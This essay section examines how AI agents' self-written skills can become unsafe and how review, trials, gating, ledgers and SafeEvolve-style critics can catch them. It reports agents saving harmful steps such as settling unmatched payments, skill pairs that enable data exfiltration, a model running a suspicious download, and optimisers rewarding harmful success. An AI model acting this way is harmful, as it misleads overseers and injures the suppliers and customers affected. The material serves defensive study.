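People and automatic checks can catch many bad skills, but only if skills arrive slowly enough for someone to review them and the checks look for harm as well as success. This matters because the strongest safety argument for capture is that it lets people review an agent's method. Nobody can read an improvised method in advance because the agent works it out during the task. If the agent follows a saved skill, the bookkeeper can read the procedure before April's run, test it on March's invoices, compare it with the previous version and withdraw it if it is wrong. The line about settling payments under 50 euros is dangerous because it stays in the skill, but that also means someone can find and delete it.

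### What a reviewer learns from the text

The argument holds only if the text of a skill largely determines what the agent does. *AIP* (Blumenfeld and Webber, 2026) cites evidence that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can shift a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. A skill written in prose is a prompt that the agent interprets on every run, so two versions that look equivalent to a reviewer may work differently.

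Agents also don't always follow a skill as written. In Han and colleagues' tests, even the best models carried out less than two thirds of the required steps. So a bookkeeper who approves the line "Never mark an invoice as paid on a guess" can't be sure the agent will obey it. Shao and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which agents used a sound program on a task that needed extra checks.

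Reading a skill works best for finding instructions that are plainly wrong. But most of the unsafe skills in the misevolution experiment would have looked legitimate to anyone except a security specialist. A bookkeeper who would probably question the 50-euro line might still accept a backup step that sends the bank file to an unfamiliar address.

### Skills that are unsafe together

A reviewer can also approve two harmless skills that create a risk together. Suppose one skill lets an agent read the company's bank files and another lets it email suppliers. An agent with both can send bank data outside the company, although neither skill contains that instruction. To check every pair in a library of 200 skills, a reviewer would have to examine 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs.

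Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured this risk among 1,520 skills from the marketplace ClawHub. A scanner labelled each skill with the abilities it gives an agent, such as reading files, sending data over a network or starting programs. The researchers defined ten dangerous combinations of abilities and found that 651 skills contained none of them. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, the scanner flagged 22.25% because the two skills together completed a dangerous combination.

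Most flags were false alarms, since the scanner only matches patterns in text and code. Two AI models and then a person checked 200 flagged cases. Wang and colleagues weighted the results by how common each combination was, and estimate that 18.2% of the flagged cases were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). With a further assumption about pairs flagged more than once, that comes to about 4% of all pairs. The person could see the models' verdicts while judging, which may have influenced the result.

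A risky pair of skills can make a harmful action possible, but whether the agent takes it depends on the model. Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of skills that let them download and run a suspicious program, then directly asked them to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and also tried to run the file in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test that varied only the skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials.

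Counting pairs still understates the problem. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) argues that risk depends on the path an agent takes through several skills, which varies with the task. Two skills may be unrelated in one task but connected in another. For example, a security-audit skill might produce a report that is only advice but makes a later installation seem justified. A library of 200 skills has about 7.9 million possible sequences of three different skills, so nobody could review them all in advance.

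### A reviewer's workload

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents complete 50 sessions a day and a person needs 10 minutes to review each change to a skill. If every session must produce a change, as under the CNCF mandate, review takes 500 minutes a day, which is more than one full-time job. If the rule covers only recurring work and one session in ten produces a change, review takes 50 minutes a day.

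That lighter load still amounts to 1,250 changes in a year of 250 working days. If 1% of them contain an unsafe step and the reviewer catches four in five, two or three unsafe changes will enter the library each year. Each could affect every later run of its task.

Checking combinations of skills takes much longer. Adding a skill to a library of 200 creates 200 new pairs. At the rates from ClawHub, the scanner would flag about 45 of them, and about eight would be real risks. Reviewing the flagged pairs at three minutes each would take two and a quarter hours, more than 13 times as long as reviewing the skill itself. A company's rates could be lower because its own skills may be less varied than those in a public marketplace.

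Restricting what each job can do takes less work. If the harness gives the invoice job access to the bank file but no way to send messages, the skill for emailing suppliers can't complete a dangerous combination during that job. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation alongside an automatic check at installation. Their checker takes less than a millisecond, so the slow part is people sorting through its flags.

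### Checks before a skill enters the library

#### Human approval

Nous Research leaves Hermes Agent's approval setting off by default. If a user turns it on, the harness holds every creation, edit or deletion of a skill until the user approves or rejects it, whether the change was made during a conversation or by the background review. The user can list the pending changes with a one-line summary of each and compare the old and new text.

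This setting is easy to use carelessly. One command approves everything pending, and chat apps show only a shortened comparison of long changes. A bookkeeper who reviews skills on a phone could approve a line that never appeared on the screen.

Hermes Agent also has an optional scanner that looks for dangerous patterns in skills the agent has written. Separately, according to Nous Research, a second model checks the agent's commands by default. It approves low-risk commands, blocks dangerous ones and refers uncertain cases to the user. This check might stop a command that deletes a disk, but marking an 18-euro payment as settled looks like ordinary bookkeeping. The default settings therefore do little to stop a bad business rule from entering the library and taking effect.

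#### Trial runs

A trial on cases with known answers shows how an agent applies the skill's text. To test safety, the trial should include cases where the agent ought to stop and ask, such as a small payment with no matching invoice. It should also record which files the agent opens and what it sends, because the agent could produce a correct list of payments and still send the bank file outside the company.

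A trial also needs the right definition of success. SkillOpt, one of the learning methods in the misevolution experiment, adopts a new version of a skill only if it scores higher than the old one on test runs. In that experiment, completing a harmful request counted as success, so Mao and colleagues note that an edit could pass by making the agent better at causing harm.

#### Skill-Pro's gate

Trials cost money, so Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, test new skills against records of past runs. A model first reviews a batch of runs that used the old skill and suggests changes to when the skill starts, what it tells the agent to do and when it stops. It combines the suggestions that recur across runs and writes several candidates. The gate then asks, for each action in the records, how much more likely the model would have been to take that action with the new skill:

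ρ = P(action | situation, new skill) / P(action | situation, old skill)

Let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better the rest of the run went than a running average. The action contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

to the candidate's score, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The gate averages these contributions and admits the best candidate if its score is above zero.

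Suppose ε is 0.2 and the new skill makes an action 1.5 times as likely. If the action went well (A = 0.5), the limit reduces its credit from 0.75 to 0.6, which is added to the total. If it went badly (A = −0.5), the full 0.75 is subtracted. A candidate therefore gains little from departing sharply from the old skill, but receives the full penalty for making bad actions more likely.

Mi and colleagues tested the gate on Mastermind, a code-guessing game, using the small model Gemma 2 9B. About 59% of candidates passed. The table shows the average score in the game.

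| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned skills, with the gate | 0.606 |
| Starting skills, never revised | 0.482 |
| Learned skills, without the gate | 0.453 |
| No skills | 0.388 |

Without the gate, learning did no better than leaving the starting skills unchanged. This is good evidence against admitting every skill an agent writes, though it comes from one game with a clear score.

The gate can test a skill only on situations in the records, and it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its actions. Its threshold is also imperfect, because a candidate identical to the old skill would pass after an unusually good batch and fail after a bad one. Such a candidate has ρ = 1 throughout, so its score is the average advantage in the batch.

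The gate measures reward and has no separate test for safety. If the bookkeeper gave the March run a high rating because the books closed on time, the gate would favour a skill that made settling unmatched payments more likely.

### Records while a skill is in use

Approval applies to one version of a skill, and the agent may change the skill afterwards. Hermes Agent's background review can rewrite any skill, including those that users wrote by hand, installed from elsewhere or "pinned" to protect them from deletion. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, a reviewer who wants to see those edits before they take effect must turn on the approval setting.

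By default, Hermes Agent records each change to its skill library in a ledger. Each entry shows whether a background process, the agent or the user made the change, and identifies the versions of the files before and after it. The user can reverse a single edit without affecting the rest of the library. This would help a bookkeeper find out when the 50-euro line was added and remove it.

The ledger may be incomplete, because a change goes ahead even if the harness can't write an entry for it, and the oldest entries may disappear once the file exceeds its size limit. The "created_by" field is also misleading, because it determines whether automatic maintenance may archive a skill and doesn't reliably identify the author.

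Hermes Agent also counts how often the agent views, loads and edits each skill, but these counts don't show whether the results were right. To trace harm, a company would need to record the skill versions each run used and any later complaints or corrections. It could then find the 11 payments that the agent wrongly settled in April, though withdrawing the skill would not correct them.

### Retiring old skills

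Jiang and colleagues include monitoring for failure and retiring outdated skills in the skill life cycle. Hermes Agent handles part of this with a maintenance process called Curator. By default, it runs about once a week when the agent is idle. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, though another passage in the documentation still gives 30 and 90 days. It never deletes a skill automatically, so users can restore anything it archives.

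Those defaults work poorly for monthly tasks. If the agent matches invoices on 31 March and again on 30 April, the skill will have gone 30 days without use, and Curator could archive it just before the second job. Users can prevent this by pinning the skill or naming it in a scheduled job. Curator manages only the skills that the background review created and any others the user hands over. In one example from Nous Research, Curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone.

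The larger problem for safety is that Curator retires skills for disuse. It may archive a harmless skill for the annual accounts but will keep an unsafe one that the agent uses every week.

Curator can also use a model to merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default because it uses tokens and can change the library substantially. According to a commit message by Teknium, a Hermes Agent developer, an early version of Curator ran soon after an update and merged skills that users had written by hand, without their consent. The fix delayed the first run by a week and added a preview.

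### Deciding which experience may change the library

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a system controls what agents may learn from each run. Before the task, a separate session searches the skill library and gives the agent a few relevant skills. Afterwards, the system divides the record of the run into subtasks, each with one objective and at most one skill.

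For each subtask, SkillsVote records the evidence of success, whether to credit the skill or the agent's own exploration, and whether the agent discovered anything reusable. Only a successful subtask with a reusable discovery can change the library. The system merges discoveries that support the same lesson, then makes the smallest justified edit to an existing skill, creates a new one or does nothing.

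The table compares SkillsVote with a simpler method that turns completed runs into skills without working out what led to the result. Each figure is the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills. Both methods started with an empty skill library and updated it as the agent worked through the tasks.

| Benchmark and model | SkillsVote | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
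| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini | +1.1 | −4.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | +1.2 | −2.6 |

SkillsVote improved the overall score in all six comparisons, while the simpler method lowered it in three. The gains were small and uneven, and on the 30 hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 40.7% to 34.0% with SkillsVote. Still, the comparison suggests that a rule requiring capture after a task should let the system save nothing when nothing is worth saving.

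SkillsVote's filter also depends on what counts as success, so a careful account of why a run succeeded gives little protection if the success itself was harmful. In the misevolution experiment, where completing a harmful request counted as success, SkillsVote led to harm in 18.7% of new-session tasks on Claude Code and 2.7% on OpenClaw.

### Turning prose into steps and code

Reviewers would have less to interpret if more of a skill were code. Blumenfeld and Webber, of the database company Neo4j, developed AIP, a format that represents a skill as a graph of steps. Each step has named inputs and outputs and contains either a script or a written instruction. A model converts an existing skill into this format, and a program checks the result for missing fields and mismatched data types.

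For the invoice skill, scripts could load the bank file and match exact amounts, while a written instruction could cover unusual payments. An engineer could test the scripts, and the bookkeeper could concentrate on the steps that need judgement. A program could also search the library for skills that mark invoices as paid without an approval step. Blumenfeld and Webber propose such searches but haven't tested whether they make a library safer.

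They did test whether the format helps agents complete tasks. On 27 SkillsBench tasks, with five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% using human-written skills and 67.4% using the converted versions. The converted skills averaged higher scores on 12 tasks, lower scores on two and the same on 13. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, converted the skills and wrote many of the scripts, so some of the gain may come from its code rather than the graph.

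The structure also made some faults easier to find. One converted skill for writing job offers failed all five runs because it looked for a field called "RELOCATION" when the correct name was "RELOCATION_PACKAGE". Claude Code traced the fault to one script, and after a change to the conversion instructions, the new version passed all five. But the conversion had introduced the fault, since agents passed every run with the original prose. A converted skill therefore needs testing even if a person has already approved the original.

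The AIP format doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. On three tasks, Opus 4.7 wrote AIP skills from the task instructions alone, much as the strictest version of mandatory capture would require. Agents using these skills passed none of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 for agents using human-written skills. The scripts in Opus's skills used wrong methods, including a map projection that distorted distances and a file reader that rejected valid data.

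Code also limits who can review a skill. A bookkeeper can question a sentence about bank fees but may not understand the script that applies it. Another converted skill contained a script of about 1,100 lines, which few people would check carefully. At present, no harness enforces the steps in the graph. The agent only reads them and is supposed to follow them, so it can still skip a step that a reviewer considered essential.

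### SafeEvolve

Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve looks for harm both when an agent writes a skill and when it uses one. It can be added to any method that learns skills from experience, and it works as follows:

1. The learning method proposes a new or revised skill.
2. A model called the critic reads the skill and its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1, and marks any unsafe passages.
3. A second model, the deleter, removes those passages or narrows rules that are too broad. It can't add anything.
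4. The critic scores the result. The shorter version replaces the original if it still loads and has a lower risk score. SafeEvolve allows two rounds of deletion.
5. When a later task needs skills, SafeEvolve favours those with high estimated usefulness and low risk.
6. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent retrieved for it receives a mark. SafeEvolve retires a skill that has too many marks, too high a risk score or too little use to the agent.

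With the invoice skill, the critic might mark the line about payments under 50 euros, and the deleter could remove only that line. Forbidding additions stops the deleter from introducing a new mistake, but it also prevents SafeEvolve from restoring the missing instruction to check those payments by hand the next morning.

If the deleter can't produce a safer version, the original still enters the library with its risk score attached, and the later steps have to keep the agent from using it.

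#### Comparison with other defences

Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two learning methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. They also tested SafeEvolve-UP, a variant meant to preserve more of each skill's usefulness. Its deleter must keep the skill's structure and legitimate steps, and a shortened skill must pass a replay of some harmless tasks. If the shortened skill fails, SafeEvolve-UP puts the original in a reversible quarantine. Before retiring a suspect skill, SafeEvolve-UP lowers its ranking and quarantines it.

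Two other defences were already available for OpenClaw. SecureClaw audits the agent's setup and tightens it using fixed rules. ClawKeeper combines safety skills, software that acts while the agent runs, and a separate program that monitors the agent. A further comparison used SafeEvolve's controls but gave them information only about usefulness. The table shows the results for harmless tasks in a new session.

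| Defence | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% | 35.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% | 30.7% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% | 25.3% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% | 11.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% | 24.7% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% | 8.7% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, causing harm in six of 150 tasks, compared with seven of 150 for SecureClaw. But SecureClaw completed 29 more tasks, so on these figures it offers the better balance of safety and usefulness. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter if another safeguard failed.

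The comparison method that considered only usefulness achieved about three quarters of SafeEvolve's reduction in harm and raised task completion well above the level with no defence. Ordinary quality control may therefore remove many unsafe steps because they don't help with the task. However, the usefulness-only method left many unsafe skills in circulation, and harm was still twice as common as with SafeEvolve.

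Mao and colleagues also removed parts of SafeEvolve one at a time. Without retirement, task completion rose from 40.7% to 60.7%, while the number of harmful tasks rose only from six to eight. Retirement seems to have caused most of the loss in usefulness, perhaps because SafeEvolve attributes the harm to every skill retrieved for a harmful task, including skills that didn't contribute to it. Without the deleter, the number of harmful tasks rose to 11.

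These results come from one harness and one model, and the differences of one or two tasks could be due to chance. SafeEvolve also barely reduced compliance with openly harmful requests, from 70.4% to 66.0%. Its marks for harm are useful only if something recognises the harm. In the invoice example, nobody noticed the wrongly settled payments in April, so the skill would have received no mark.

### The minimum for a mandatory rule

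A rule can require an agent to draft a skill without requiring the harness to add it to the library. Agents should not be able to retrieve a draft until it passes a trial. Hermes Agent similarly holds pending changes back until the user approves them. The trial should use a fresh agent, include cases where that agent ought to stop, and check for side effects as well as correct answers. The system must also be able to reject a draft and still count the task as finished.

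A person should approve any skill that can move money, delete records, change permissions or send data outside the company. Automatic trials may be enough for a skill that only formats a report. Later edits need the same checks as the first version, because one new line can make an approved skill unsafe. The harness should limit each job's permissions, record which skill versions the job uses, and let staff suspend a skill as soon as they report harm.

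Garry Tan's rule would need to require the bookkeeper to review the skill file along with the ten matched invoices. The CNCF mandate already sends the skill to a reviewer, but its checklist would need to require a successful trial. If the agent must write a skill before its first attempt, there may be no solved cases to test the skill on. The company would then have to supply some, or keep the draft out of the library until the agent has done the work.

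The agent can draft a skill in minutes at little cost, but most of the work of checking it falls on reviewers. Users also lose out when a defence makes the agent less useful. With SafeEvolve, OpenClaw completed 19 fewer of the 150 tasks than it did with no defence, and somebody would have to do that work another way. If the company skips the checks, the harm may fall on a supplier whose payment goes missing or a customer whose data leaks, neither of whom had any say in the rule. The company should therefore decide how much reviewer time it will fund before it decides how much skill capture to require. If each change takes 10 minutes to review, one hour a day is enough to review six changes.
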